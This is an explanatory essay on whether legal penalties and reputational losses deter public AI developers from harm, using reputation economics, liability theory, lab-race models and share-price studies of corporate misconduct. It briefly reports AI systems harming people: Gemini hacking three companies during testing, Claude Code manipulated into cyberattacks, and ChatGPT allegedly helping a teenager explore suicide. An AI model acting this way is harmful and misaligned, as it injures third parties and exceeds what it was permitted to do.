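# Do reputational and financial costs deter public companies from harmful AI behaviour?

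## What is the claim, and which companies does it concern?

Many people conclude that the prospect of legal penalties and reputational losses already keeps artificial intelligence (AI) companies careful. A government that agrees has less reason to write its own safety rules. The claim concerns public companies, whose shares trade on a stock exchange and which must publish regular financial reports. Most of the American organisations that build the most capable AI systems are now public companies or belong to one. When one of their systems does harm, courts and regulators may impose a legal penalty, meaning the fines, damages, settlements and ordered repairs that the company pays for. Customers may also leave, investors may sell, and suppliers or employees may ask for better terms. The company's reputational loss is the resulting fall in its value, over and above the legal penalty.

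The claim is strongest for a company with a famous brand, large business customers and shares that investors can sell within seconds. Testing a model for another month, or training it to refuse some class of requests, costs such a company a fairly predictable sum. One widely reported harm can lead to lost contracts, a lawsuit and a fall in its market value, which together may far exceed what it saved by skipping the tests. Its managers can work this out, so according to the claim the company will prevent harmful outputs out of self-interest, without being ordered to. This depends on carelessness costing more than it saves, which is a question of fact, and the answer may differ between harms. The claim doesn't require managers to be good people or companies to prevent every harm.

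### Who makes the claim

The economist Robin Hanson has argued that competition and liability will limit the harms of AI systems just as they limit the damage that companies do. The explainer *Can't we limit damage from AI systems in the same ways* gives the example of a household robot that is asked to put a knife in the dishwasher and stabs its owner instead. The owner or the surviving family can sue the manufacturer and buy a different brand next time, so over the years manufacturers have a strong incentive to build robots that don't do this. The explainer adds that this reasoning holds only while AI systems stay within the legal system, because lawsuits and lost sales would not restrain an AI able to bypass or destroy it.

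Others put more weight on brands than on courts. A column in the technology news site SiliconANGLE (2024) warned that "AI mismanagement can lead to catastrophic reputational damage", described good governance as a way to stand out from rivals, and predicted that corporate interests would prevail whatever the political climate. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, was also confident that developers would avoid unsafe AI, but he relied on experts' judgment rather than markets. At a press event in Paris, he said, "if you realize it's not safe, you just don't build it" (Fortune, 2023). His remark doesn't address developers who realise too late that their system is unsafe.

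In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), who all worked at OpenAI at the time, examined the argument more carefully than any of these and were only half persuaded. They began with the standard economics of product safety. Suppose a company knows how safe its product is, and buyers either know before they buy or find out from what goes wrong afterwards. Buyers who care about safety will then refuse a dangerous product or pay less for it. A company that expects to deal with the same customers and regulators for years must also consider damage to its reputation, the cost of litigation and the burdensome rules that a scandal can bring on its industry. If markets worked well and everyone had perfect information, companies would spend the socially optimal amount on safety.

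Askell and her colleagues argued that AI companies face the same incentives in a weaker form. A buyer can't inspect a neural network (a program that gets its behaviour from training on data, not from written instructions) any more than a passenger can inspect an aircraft's software. The developer often can't predict its failures either, and a developer that overrates its system's safety will, in good faith, spend too little on it. Many of the harms fall on third parties, people who have no dealings with the company. For example, a biased tool for assessing defendants before trial is more likely to hurt the accused than the authority that bought it. Waiting to see which products fail is a poor way for buyers to judge safety when a single failure may be catastrophic. And since a company can't pay out more than it has, it is likely to give too little weight to the worst outcomes.

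Askell and colleagues argue that competition makes matters worse. When several companies are building similar systems and the first to finish gains the most, one company can improve its expected place in the race by cutting safety testing to move faster. That worsens the others' expected places, so they have a reason to cut too. They all end up roughly where they would have been anyway, but with riskier products. Drug companies also profit from reaching the market early, yet they don't behave like this. According to Askell and colleagues, the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market forces have together made safety failures expensive in established industries. This partly supports the claim, because it means that costs can discipline an industry. But the discipline came partly from regulators, and the claim is that companies will take care without being told to.

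The paper is theoretical and doesn't measure how companies behave. It also deliberately leans towards pessimism. The race it describes depends on at least a moderate first-mover advantage, which it acknowledges may not exist in AI. It assumes that companies care only about profit, which it acknowledges is unrealistic, on the grounds that other motives would rarely push against safety.

### Who doubts it

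According to *‘Godfather of AI’ Demands Strict Regulations*, Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and one of the founders of modern AI, told BBC Radio 4 in December 2024 that only government regulation can "force those big companies to do more research on safety". His reason, given in a profile attached to CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI design*, is that large publicly traded companies have "a fiducial duty to try and maximize the profits for shareholders", and no such duty to avoid harming humanity. This is an incomplete rebuttal, because supporters of the claim agree that companies pursue profit and add that harm is bad for profit. Hinton also needs the premise that the harms he fears would not reduce profits in time to change anyone's behaviour. That premise is easy to accept for human extinction, to which he gave a 10% to 20% chance, because no customers would remain to take their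 business elsewhere. It is much less obvious for a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice.

Ramakrishnan raises a different worry in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He defends a large role for tort law, under which injured people sue for compensation, but expects the threat of liability to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing poorly understood risks. Because society depends heavily on those developers to find the risks, he considers liability after the fact, used alone, "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse". He wants government bodies or neutral experts to check the developers' work beforehand. If he is right, a higher expected legal penalty could make companies more careful about known dangers but less willing to investigate unknown ones. His objection applies less strongly to reputational costs, although a company worried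 about its reputation also has reasons to keep bad findings quiet.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether the costs are large enough. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) described forcing companies to pay for harm as possibly one of the strongest incentives to prevent it. An essay in the magazine Noema made the same case and argued that existing American tort law falls short of imposing those costs. People who want to raise the costs evidently believe that companies respond to them, but think they are currently too low. AI Frontiers' *Catalytic Regulation* argued that safety can sell, since Volvo bet on seat belts and became one of the best-known car brands in the world, but that AI still needs its "Volvo moment". It suggested that tax credits for safety research and government purchasing of verified-safe systems could help to bring that about.

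### What counts as harmful behaviour

An AI incident is an event in which the use or failure of an AI system leads to harm. The term covers very different events, and the claim fits some better than others.

The simplest case is a harmful answer to a user. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, who died at sixteen, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had helped him explore ways to kill himself. OpenAI replied that Raine was at risk before he used ChatGPT and had broken its terms of use. The injured person was a customer, and the family knew which company to sue.

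AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, can also do harm through their actions. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* recounts that Google revealed its Gemini model had hacked three companies during testing in May 2026. The companies did not need to be Gemini customers to be harmed in this way.

Sometimes a user deliberately uses a model to cause harm. In November 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, said that it had disrupted a cyberattack by a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Fortune, the group had manipulated Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to try to break into around 30 technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Much of the blame in such a case goes to the attacker, and how much the developer deserves is debatable.

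Other harms are spread so thinly that no single event stands out. Askell and colleagues gave the example of declining trust in online sources as AI-made material multiplies. Everyone who reads the news is harmed a little, many companies contribute, and it would be hard to hold any one of them liable.

### Developers, deployers and kinds of model

A model's developer is the organisation that trained it, and a deployer is an organisation that uses it in a product or service. Google is both when it offers Gemini to the public. When an airline builds a help desk on another organisation's model, the airline is the deployer. A passenger who gets a wrong answer about a refund will probably blame the airline, and the developer may never hear about it.

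It also matters who holds the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model responds. Users can reach a closed model only through the developer's service, so the developer can watch for abuse and shut accounts. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download them and run the model on their own machines. A leaked model is one whose weights became available without the developer's consent, for instance through theft. An altered model is one that someone other than the developer has changed, perhaps by training it further until it stops refusing dangerous requests. These categories overlap because anyone with the weights of an open or leaked model can alter it.

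The claim applies most naturally to closed models, where the company that trained the system also runs it and sells it under its own name. Once a model's weights are public, a harm may be much harder to trace to the developer, and people disagree sharply about how much reputational and financial pressure remains.

### Which developers are public

Ramakrishnan named OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as examples of the few companies that dominate frontier AI development, with Amazon and Microsoft as close partners that supply computing power. Both partners also develop their own models. In China, Alibaba is a leading developer of open-weight models. Their status in December 2026 is as follows.

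| Developer | Status |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Public, through its parent company Alphabet |
| Meta | Public |
| Microsoft | Public |
| Amazon | Public |
| Alibaba | Public |
| xAI | Public, through SpaceX, its owner since February 2026 |
| Anthropic | Public since 19 November 2026 |
| OpenAI | Private |

Two of these entries are very recent. Ruwitch (2026) reported in *SpaceX blasts off with a record-breaking $75 billion IPO* that SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, raised about $75 billion in its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. The shares, offered at $135, were due to begin trading on the Nasdaq exchange on 12 June, according to Ruwitch (2026) in *It's SpaceX's first day on the stock market*. Anthropic has had a public share price for little more than two weeks. Any long record of how investors react to AI incidents therefore has to come from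 companies such as Alphabet and Microsoft, which earn a great deal of money from other things. This complicates the claim, because a scandal over one chatbot could damage the parent company's much larger business, which gives it more to lose, or could have little effect beside its profits from advertising or office software.

OpenAI filed confidentially for an IPO in June 2026. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a listing that year, saying that "given everything happening with safety" it would be an "ill-advised moment to go public" (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*). On 4 November its president, Greg Brockman, said he expected the company to be ready for an IPO in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*).

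Altman's explanation, if taken at face value, is a small piece of evidence that public alarm about AI can affect a company's plans before it goes public. He spoke days after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, then still private, with a public warning about the dangers of the technology. Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, accepted that the safety fears were valid but wondered whether it is easier to talk about an apocalyptic future than about present concerns.

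Private developers can also lose customers. Kitson reported that most of OpenAI's revenue comes from businesses. A business that builds a product on a model has its own reputation to protect. Kahn's *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* described how Anthropic's emphasis on safety was helping it win large corporate customers while it was a private company valued at $183 billion. Commercial pressure can also work against safety. In February 2026, Fortune's *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* portrayed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as trying to balance the two.

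Investors in a private company can refuse to fund the next round or demand changes in return for their money, but they can't easily sell as soon as bad news breaks. According to Garfinkle, investors have put more than $180 billion into OpenAI, and for now most of them have to wait to sell. OpenAI also doesn't have to publish the regular financial reports in which a public company must tell its shareholders about the risks it faces.

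## How would harm done by an AI system come to cost its maker money?

Harm done by an AI system costs its maker money only if people find out about it, someone traces it to the company, and someone with the power to impose a cost then uses that power. Adam Raine's parents, for example, got as far as suing OpenAI.

Many harms never cost the maker money. A job applicant whom a screening model wrongly rejects may never learn that a model read the application. Someone who loses money to a fraudulent email usually can't tell which model wrote it, or whether any did. And a person who can identify the company may have lost too little to justify hiring a lawyer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or difficult to trace. Delay weakens the incentive even when the harm is eventually traced, because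 companies give less weight to a cost ten years away than to a saving today, and the managers who made the saving may have left by then.

If a lawsuit makes a company's internal documents public, customers who read about them may leave. An essay on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2017) argued that people who would leave it to the market to discipline companies underestimate how much legal action helps the market do so. It criticised the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator, for letting defendants settle without admitting or denying the allegations, because such settlements reveal too little to the public. By the same reasoning, an AI company that quietly settles with an injured user might avoid a reputational loss larger than the settlement payment.

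### What a careless company has to lose

Economists developed their account of how reputation disciplines sellers with ordinary goods in mind. In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) asked what would stop a firm from cheating its customers if no court enforced its promises. They assumed that buyers can't judge quality before they pay and that managers don't value honesty for its own sake. They also assumed that buyers talk to one another at no cost, so a firm that cheats one of them loses all its future sales.

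Klein and Leffler showed that the threat of losing future sales isn't enough by itself to keep a firm honest. In a perfectly competitive market, the price just covers the cost of making the good product, so an honest firm earns nothing extra on future sales and loses nothing by forfeiting them. It does better to make the cheap version, sell it once at the full price and leave. A firm has a reason to stay honest only if it earns a continuing profit that it would lose by cheating. Buyers provide that profit by paying more than the product costs to make, and Klein and Leffler compared this extra amount to "protection money".

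Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, worked out how large that extra amount must be. The derivation, which he gave in an earlier working paper, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (1980), takes only a few lines. A firm that stays honest earns the price minus the cost of high quality, now and in every later period. At an interest rate r, that stream is worth (1 + r)/r times one period's profit. A firm that cheats earns the price minus the cost of low quality, once. Call the gap between the price and the cost of high quality the premium. Honesty pays when the first sum is at least as large as the second, which simplifies to:

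premium / interest rate ≥ cost of high quality − cost of low quality

Suppose a careful version of an AI service costs its maker $100 a year per customer and a careless version costs $80. With interest at 5%, a premium of $1 a year is enough to keep the maker careful, because $1 a year forever is worth $20 today, as much as a year of carelessness would save. That is a very cheap guarantee, which helps explain the optimism about brands.

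The $1 premium assumes that customers notice the difference within a year. Shapiro showed that slow or unreliable detection has the same effect as a higher interest rate, and he gave safety features as an example of something hard to judge even after purchase. If customers take five years to discover the carelessness, his formula raises the necessary premium to about $5.50. If they have a one in ten chance of noticing each year, it rises to $10. In a related article, *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation* (1982), he concluded that reputation can work only imperfectly because it rewards good quality after a delay.

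Klein and Leffler's analysis also helps explain how much a large parent company has at stake in one product. Firms build up assets, such as a famous name or years of advertising, that lose their value if customers leave. The risk of losing these assets gives firms a reason to behave well. If customers who receive one bad product buy less of everything the firm sells, a bad product puts all the firm's sales at risk. How much Alphabet has at stake in Gemini therefore depends on whether customers connect it with the company's other products.

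Expected growth strengthens a firm's incentive to stay honest. Klein and Leffler noted that a firm needs a smaller premium today if its customers expect its sales to grow, since more of its profit lies in the future. This applies to AI developers, which have good reason to protect future sales. But the incentive fails if everyone knows which period will be the firm's last. The firm will cheat in that period because it has no later sales to lose. Buyers foresee this and refuse to pay the premium then, so the firm has no reason to be honest in the period before either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. Klein and Leffler added that reputation can still keep a firm honest if nobody knows when its last period will be. An AI company that believes its next release will decide whether it survives isn't quite in its last period, but it has some of the same reasons to give less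 weight to future customers.

The theory also requires customers to know which firm made which product. When they can't tell firms apart, one firm's bad product lowers sales across the whole industry, and the firm responsible bears only a fraction of the loss. This condition is especially hard to meet with downloadable models.

### Customers and strangers

In Klein and Leffler's account, a customer leaves because she expects the firm to treat her badly next time, whether or not she is angry on anyone's behalf. Others who do business with the firm act from the same self-interest. An investor who has read false accounts will pay less for the shares, and a supplier who has waited months for payment will ask for cash in advance.

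Third parties cannot punish a company by taking their business elsewhere. If its factory poisons a river, the people who fish downstream have no purchases to withdraw, and its customers learn little about the quality of what they buy. The theory therefore predicts a large reputational loss when a company harms those it does business with, and little or none when it harms third parties. Economists have tested this prediction on misconduct in other industries.

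Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, drew a legal conclusion from the same distinction. They argued that product liability adds little to the safety of many widely sold products, because market forces and safety regulations already push manufacturers to be careful. Researchers had studied several such products, they reported, and had found no measurable gain in safety from product liability for any of them. They considered the case for liability stronger when the victims are strangers, such as fishermen after an oil spill or homeowners near an exploding chemical plant, because the market does not penalise a company for harming them. Their argument gives only limited support for relying on market pressure alone for chatbots, because their scepticism about lawsuits rests partly on the close supervision that regulators give the products they described, such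 as drugs and cars.

Harm to strangers can still reduce the company's income. Customers may boycott it out of moral conviction, although each would have to give up a product they prefer and is tempted to leave the boycott to others. The harm may also reveal a problem with the product that matters to customers. A business that hears that an AI agent broke into another company's computers may reasonably wonder what the agent would do on its own network.

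Harm can also cost a developer money through the companies that deploy its model. A passenger misled by an airline's chatbot may have no dealings with the developer of the underlying model, but the airline is the developer's customer. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which one developer sells access to several competing firms. It assumes that only these firms lose money directly from accidents, through reputational losses or regulatory penalties, and that the developer owes no damages. The developer still has a reason to invest in safety, because a safer model is worth more to the firms and it can bargain for a higher fee. But it doesn't capture the whole gain, so it may invest less than would be best for the industry's profits or for the economic welfare of everyone in the market.

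### How much safety the expected cost would buy

Suppose that a company spends an amount x on making a system safer, and let p(x) be the chance that the system then causes a serious harm. Extra spending lowers this chance, but by less and less. If the harm happens, the company expects to lose

C = d·a·(L + R)

where d is the chance that the harm becomes known and a is the chance that someone then traces it to the company. L is the legal penalty and R the reputational loss. A company that cares only about money chooses x to make its total expected cost, x + p(x)·C, as small as possible.

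Society bears the full harm, H, whether or not anyone discovers it, so the best level of spending for society is the one that minimises x + p(x)·H. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) defines the efficient level of care in the same way. The company spends this amount only if C equals H.

An invented example shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose the probability of harm is p(x) = 0.2·exp(−x/20), where x is the company's spending on prevention in millions of dollars. A company that spends nothing has a 20% risk, and each further $20 million cuts the remaining risk by a little under two thirds. If the full harm is $1,000 million, the best amount for society is $46.1 million, which reduces the risk to 2%. Beyond that, another $1 million would prevent less than $1 million of expected harm.

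Now suppose a company has an 80% chance of the harm becoming known (d = 0.8), after which it would certainly be attributed to the company (a = 1), and the company would lose 500 in penalties and reputation together. Its expected cost, C, is 400, and it spends 27.7, which leaves a risk of 5%. The company therefore removes three quarters of the original risk, even though its potential loss is only half as large as the harm and it has a one in five chance of avoiding that loss. This supports the view that imperfect incentives can do a lot of good.

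The result is much worse if attribution fails. If a falls to 0.25, so that investigators trace only one discovered harm in four to the company, C drops to 100 and the company spends nothing on safety. The first million of safety spending is the most productive, and it lowers the risk by about one percentage point. When C is 100, that reduces the expected cost by about one million, so the spending only breaks even.

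The counterparty prediction has a similar effect. Suppose 150 of the 500 is a legal penalty and 350 is reputational loss. If the victims are strangers to the company and the reputational loss vanishes, the company spends only 3.6.

| Situation (amounts in $ millions) | Expected cost to the company if harm occurs (C) | Safety spending | Remaining risk | Spending plus expected harm to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
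| Best outcome for society | 1,000 (equal to H) | 46.1 | 2% | 66.1 |
| Attribution certain | 400 | 27.7 | 5% | 77.7 |
| Attribution certain, victims are strangers | 120 | 3.6 | 16.7% | 170.3 |
| Attribution one time in four | 100 | 0 | 20% | 200 |

Real risks won't follow this curve, and nobody knows p(x) for a frontier model. With a different curve, the company might still spend something when attribution is low. But under any reasonable choice of numbers, the company responds to the product of d, a and L + R, so a large penalty achieves little when harms are rarely traced to the company.

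The company can lower its expected cost either by making the system safer or by making the harm harder to discover. In the case with certain attribution, halving d from 0.8 to 0.4 would be worth 13.9 million to the company, half of what it was spending on safety. It would then cut its safety spending to 13.9 million, and the risk would double to 10%. Bigger penalties also make concealment more valuable. Ramakrishnan raises a version of this problem, worrying that liability discourages developers from investigating their own systems.

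One remedy is to make the penalty larger than the harm. Shavell's *The Optimal Level of Corporate Liability* states the usual economic rule that a company's liability to strangers should generally equal the harm it does. The company then takes appropriate care, and its prices reflect the full cost of what it makes. When some harms go undetected, however, the company has to pay more in the remaining cases to make up the difference. In the example, L + R would have to be 1,250 if attribution were certain, and 5,000 if it succeeded one time in four. Courts would seldom impose penalties that large, and many companies couldn't pay them.

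### When the harm is larger than the company

Shavell called an injurer who can't pay the full amount of a judgment "judgment proof". Someone with $30,000 treats an accident that would make him liable for $100,000 exactly like one that would make him liable for $30,000, because either would take everything he has. Likewise, a company's legal penalties and reputational losses both come out of what it is worth, so once a harm is large enough to wipe that out, the prospect of a still larger harm adds no deterrence.

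Suppose the company in the example is worth 500 and the possible harm rises from 1,000 to 10,000. Society would now want it to spend 92.1, which would reduce the risk to 0.2%. The company would still spend only 27.7 and leave the risk at 5%, 25 times as high as society would want. The limit set by a company's worth rarely matters for the largest public companies, since a wrongful-death suit is tiny beside the value of Alphabet or Microsoft. It matters for small deployers, start-ups and, when the harm is catastrophic, companies of any size.

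According to Shavell, a judgment-proof company takes too little care and also takes up dangerous activities that it should avoid altogether. His example was an electric utility with $100 million in assets that decides to build a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. The utility might not build the plant if it had to pay for all the losses. An AI developer faces the same type of choice when it decides whether to release a dangerous model at all, as opposed to how thoroughly to test it.

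How much care a company takes depends partly on the legal rule. Under strict liability, a company pays for any harm it causes. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less care than the law required. Shavell proved that negligence can induce full care from a company whose assets are smaller than the harm. The earlier example, with a harm of 1,000, shows how, if we ignore reputation and assume that every harm is discovered and traced to the company. Under strict liability, a company worth 400 would spend 27.7 on care and expect to pay another 20 in damages, for a total of 47.7. Under negligence, it could spend 46.1, the amount best for society, and owe nothing. This is cheaper, so it would take full care. But a court has to know what full care would have been, which is hard to determine when even the developer can't predict how its system will fail.

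Compulsory insurance might help, because an injurer who is short of money has little reason to buy insurance voluntarily. If Shavell's injurer with $30,000 bought full cover for a liability of $100,000, 70% of his premium would pay for losses that he would otherwise leave to his victims. Forcing him to buy it makes him face the whole expected loss, but its effect on his care depends on the insurer. If the insurer can observe his precautions and set his premium accordingly, he will take the right amount of care. If it can't, he has no reason to take any, and harm may be more likely than if he were uninsured and afraid of losing his savings. A law could instead require a minimum level of assets, but *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) warns that this may also keep out some parties with few assets who ought to take part. Shavell's 1986 article also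 considered making parent companies pay for harm done by their subsidiaries, which would matter for a lab inside a larger group.

Economists have often used the same name for companies that escape detection and companies that can't pay. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan proposed separating the two in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, and the spending model shows why this is useful. Doubling the penalty restores the incentive of a rich company that escapes half the time, but does nothing when a poor company can't pay. Both problems weaken liability, and Shavell includes both among the considerations for choosing between lawsuits and safety rules in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Regulation has a weakness too, because regulators often know less about the risk than the company does. In a companion model, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*,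 Shavell found that using liability and regulation together is generally better than relying on either alone.

### What rivals change

The example so far counts only the money spent on safety. Safety work also takes time, and a company that delays a model for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out. Suppose the penalties stay the same, but every dollar of safety work also costs the company a dollar in lost sales. The company with an expected cost of 400 then halves its safety spending from 27.7 to 13.9, and the risk doubles to 10%. If every dollar of safety work costs three dollars in lost sales, the company spends nothing on safety.

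Askell and colleagues described how this can lead rival labs to cut corners in response to one another. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, modelled a related problem, the speed at which rival labs develop more capable systems. In the model, labs compete for a commercial prize that tends to go to whoever arrives first, and a catastrophe at any one lab destroys the value of all of them. Each lab gains from its own speed but counts only its own share of the added danger, about a third when there are three equal labs. In the main scenario, three racing labs get through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. The labs would be better off, even counting only their own interests, under a common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff, which would lengthen the period to 69 months and lower the chance of catastrophe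 to about 4%.

Gan's figures are illustrations, not estimates of the real risk. He took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then adjusted how strongly labs respond to the prize until racing at that speed made sense for them. With a much shorter race or a much lower risk, no such adjustment makes the model reproduce the assumed behaviour. A more durable result is that if a single lab slows down, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the industry gets much less protection than if the same rule bound everyone. Six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. It commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed, and in Gan's model it doesn't slow the race.

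*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which participants competed with an opponent and chose between safe and unsafe development. They responded to the opponent's last move, and those who had fallen behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option. Players in this simplified game had no brand to protect or lawyers to consult, so the experiment is better evidence about the temptation to develop unsafely than about how companies respond to it.

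Competition can also push companies towards safety, as it does in Tsoy's model. Firms that deploy AI in this model bear the cost of their own accidents, so a firm that prevents more of them has lower costs and can take business from its rivals. Tsoy found that competition generally leads these firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. Gan's model produces a race to cut corners instead, mostly because it covers a different kind of harm. Tsoy considered frequent, smaller errors, such as bad advice from a travel agency's chatbot, and assumed that extra safety training doesn't make the product less useful. Gan considered a rare catastrophe that would ruin every lab together, and left customers out of the labs' payoffs. A company could be in both situations at once, competing to give fewer wrong answers about refunds while hurrying to build a system that could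 cause such a catastrophe.

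## What has misconduct cost firms in other industries?

Klein and Leffler's account implies that a company loses far more than its legal penalties when it cheats customers or investors, but little more than the penalties when it harms people it does no business with. Economists have tested this with share prices, which reflect what investors expect a company to earn. If investors expect customers to leave or lenders to charge more, the price falls as soon as the news comes out, long before lost sales show up in the accounts.

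### Measuring a reputational loss

An event study measures how far a share price moved around a piece of news, beyond what the market as a whole explains. The researcher takes a period before the news, often about a year of trading days, and estimates how the share usually moves with the market:

expected return = α + β × market return

Here β is how strongly the share responds to the market and α is its average drift. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the expected one. Researchers usually add up the abnormal returns over a few days, in case the news leaked early or investors reacted slowly. Unrelated news can also move a single share, so they average over many companies and hope that these effects cancel out.

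Suppose a company is worth $10 billion, with a β of 1.2 and an α of zero. A newspaper reports that the company misled its customers. The market rises by 1% that day, so the company's shares should rise by 1.2%, but they fall by 2.8%. The abnormal return is −4%, and the news has cost shareholders $400 million. If investors expect $100 million in fines and damages, the other $300 million is the reputational loss, three times the legal penalty.

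The reputational loss is whatever remains after subtraction, so any error in the other numbers changes it. If investors actually expected penalties of $250 million, the reputational loss was only $150 million. The company may also have to give up a profitable practice. If misleading customers earned it an extra $5 million a year, then at 5% interest, $100 million of the fall comes from losing that income rather than from damage to its reputation.

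### Cheating investors and customers

The largest losses come from false accounts. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, studied all 585 US federal enforcement actions begun against companies for financial misrepresentation between 1978 and 2002. These companies lost 38% of their market value on average as the news came out. Part of that fall only corrected share prices that the false accounts had inflated. Karpoff and his colleagues attributed 24.5% of the loss to this correction, 8.8% to legal penalties and 66.6% to damaged reputation.

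For every dollar by which a company had inflated its value, it lost that dollar, plus 36 cents in expected legal penalties and $2.71 in reputation. The reputational loss was over 7.5 times the legal penalty. It was larger at companies that relied more on unwritten understandings with the people they dealt with, as the theory predicts. The authorities and courts imposed fines or civil settlements on the company in only 231 of the 585 cases, so counting only legal penalties would greatly understate what fraud cost these companies.

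An American fraud case can produce news for years, as an investigation leads to charges, a settlement and then private lawsuits. Researchers have to find each announcement and guess what investors already knew. British cases were easier to study until about 2011, because financial regulators normally announced a case only after finishing it and setting the penalty, and shareholder lawsuits were almost unknown. Investors therefore learned about the misconduct and how much the firm would pay for it on the same day.

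Armour, Mayer and Polo (2015) used this in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*. They started with 341 British enforcement announcements from 2001 to January 2011 and kept 40, after excluding any that concerned individuals or unlisted companies, had leaked, left the amount owed unclear, or coincided with other news. Share prices fell by an average of 1.68% over the three days around the announcement. Fines came to 0.15% of the company's value and compensation to 0.12%, so the remaining 1.41% is the reputational loss.

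That is roughly nine times the fines, the comparison that Armour and his co-authors emphasised. But compensation is also a legal penalty, and it can be much larger than the fine. In 2002 the regulator fined Abbey Life, a subsidiary of Lloyds, £1 million for mis-selling mortgage policies, and the compensation came to £140 million. The average reputational loss was about five times the fines and compensation combined.

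The reputational loss depended on whom the company had wronged. In the 26 cases where the victims were its customers or investors, the loss averaged 2.31% of the company's value, about 7.5 times what it had to pay. In the 14 cases with third-party victims, there was no reputational loss. Armour and colleagues also checked whether the fall in value might reflect profits that the companies would now have to forgo. It probably didn't, because companies caught in clearly profitable wrongdoing, such as mis-selling, lost no more than those caught in lapses that had earned them little, such as poor protection of customers' data.

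The American fraud study also found a ratio of 7.5, but the reputational loss in that study was about a quarter of the company's value. A high ratio can result from a tiny legal penalty rather than a large reputational loss. There is also some evidence that severe cases dominate this literature. Armour and colleagues note that Haslem, Hutton and Smith found smaller reputational losses in a large sample of corporate lawsuits, perhaps because it included less serious ones.

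### Harming strangers

The British third-party cases are a weak test of how investors respond when a company injures someone. Seven of the 14 were failures to report share transactions properly, and four were breaches of money-laundering rules. Customers seem unlikely to close an account over a reporting failure. The sample is also so small that, judging by the published t-statistic, it can't rule out a reputational loss of nearly 2%. Share prices rose slightly, and Armour and colleagues suggest that investors may have been relieved that the regulator hadn't found something worse. Still, the result held when they put back the cases they had discarded, and they cite Karpoff's 2012 survey, *Does Reputation Work to Discipline Corporate Misconduct?*, as evidence that most earlier research agrees.

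Pollution makes a better test, because the victims are easier to picture. *Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs* (Karpoff, Lott and Rankine, 1999) describes a typical case from 1986, in which a Kerr-McGee storage tank ruptured and spread radioactive gas over part of eastern Oklahoma, and nearby residents sued. It also suggests how pollution might damage a company's reputation despite the theory. A waste incineration firm that breaks the rules may struggle to find a town that will accept its next plant, and a company that falsifies its pollution records may make customers wonder what else it has falsified.

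*The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that companies lost significant market value after breaking environmental rules, but that the losses were similar in size to the legal penalties, leaving no detectable reputational loss. Companies that faced larger penalties also lost more value. The paper concluded that the law disciplines polluters far more than reputation does.

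According to the investment firm Mirova's summary of the study, also titled *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, the study covered 478 violations from 1980 to 2000. Share prices fell by an average of 1.69% over two days when a newspaper first reported an allegation. In the 148 cases with penalty figures, legal penalties averaged 2.26% of the company's market value, but the average loss of share value was only 0.62%. Perhaps shareholders lost less than the company paid because investors had already expected some of the clean-up costs. Without the cases that the press first reported at settlement, about a fifth of the loss could be reputational, but even that might be due to chance.

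Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the earlier analysis on the original period and on newer data, and found no significant reputational penalty on average in either. Wehrly worked on both studies, so the replication isn't fully independent. Average legal penalties were higher in the newer data but smaller relative to the companies' market values. If legal penalties are what deter polluters, that deterrent has weakened for these companies.

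| Misconduct | Cases | Average loss of value | Legal penalties, as a share of value | Reputational loss | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False accounts, US, 1978–2002 | 585 | 38% | About 3% | About 25% | Karpoff and colleagues, 2008 |
| Wrongs to customers or investors, UK, 2001–2011 | 26 | 2.62% | 0.31% | 2.31% | Armour and colleagues |
| Wrongs to third parties, UK, 2001–2011 | 14 | None | 0.19% | None | Armour and colleagues |
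| Environmental violations with penalty figures, US, 1980–2000 | 148 | 0.62% | 2.26% | Not distinguishable from zero | Karpoff and colleagues, 2005 |

(In the first row, the remaining 10% or so is the correction of the inflated price.)

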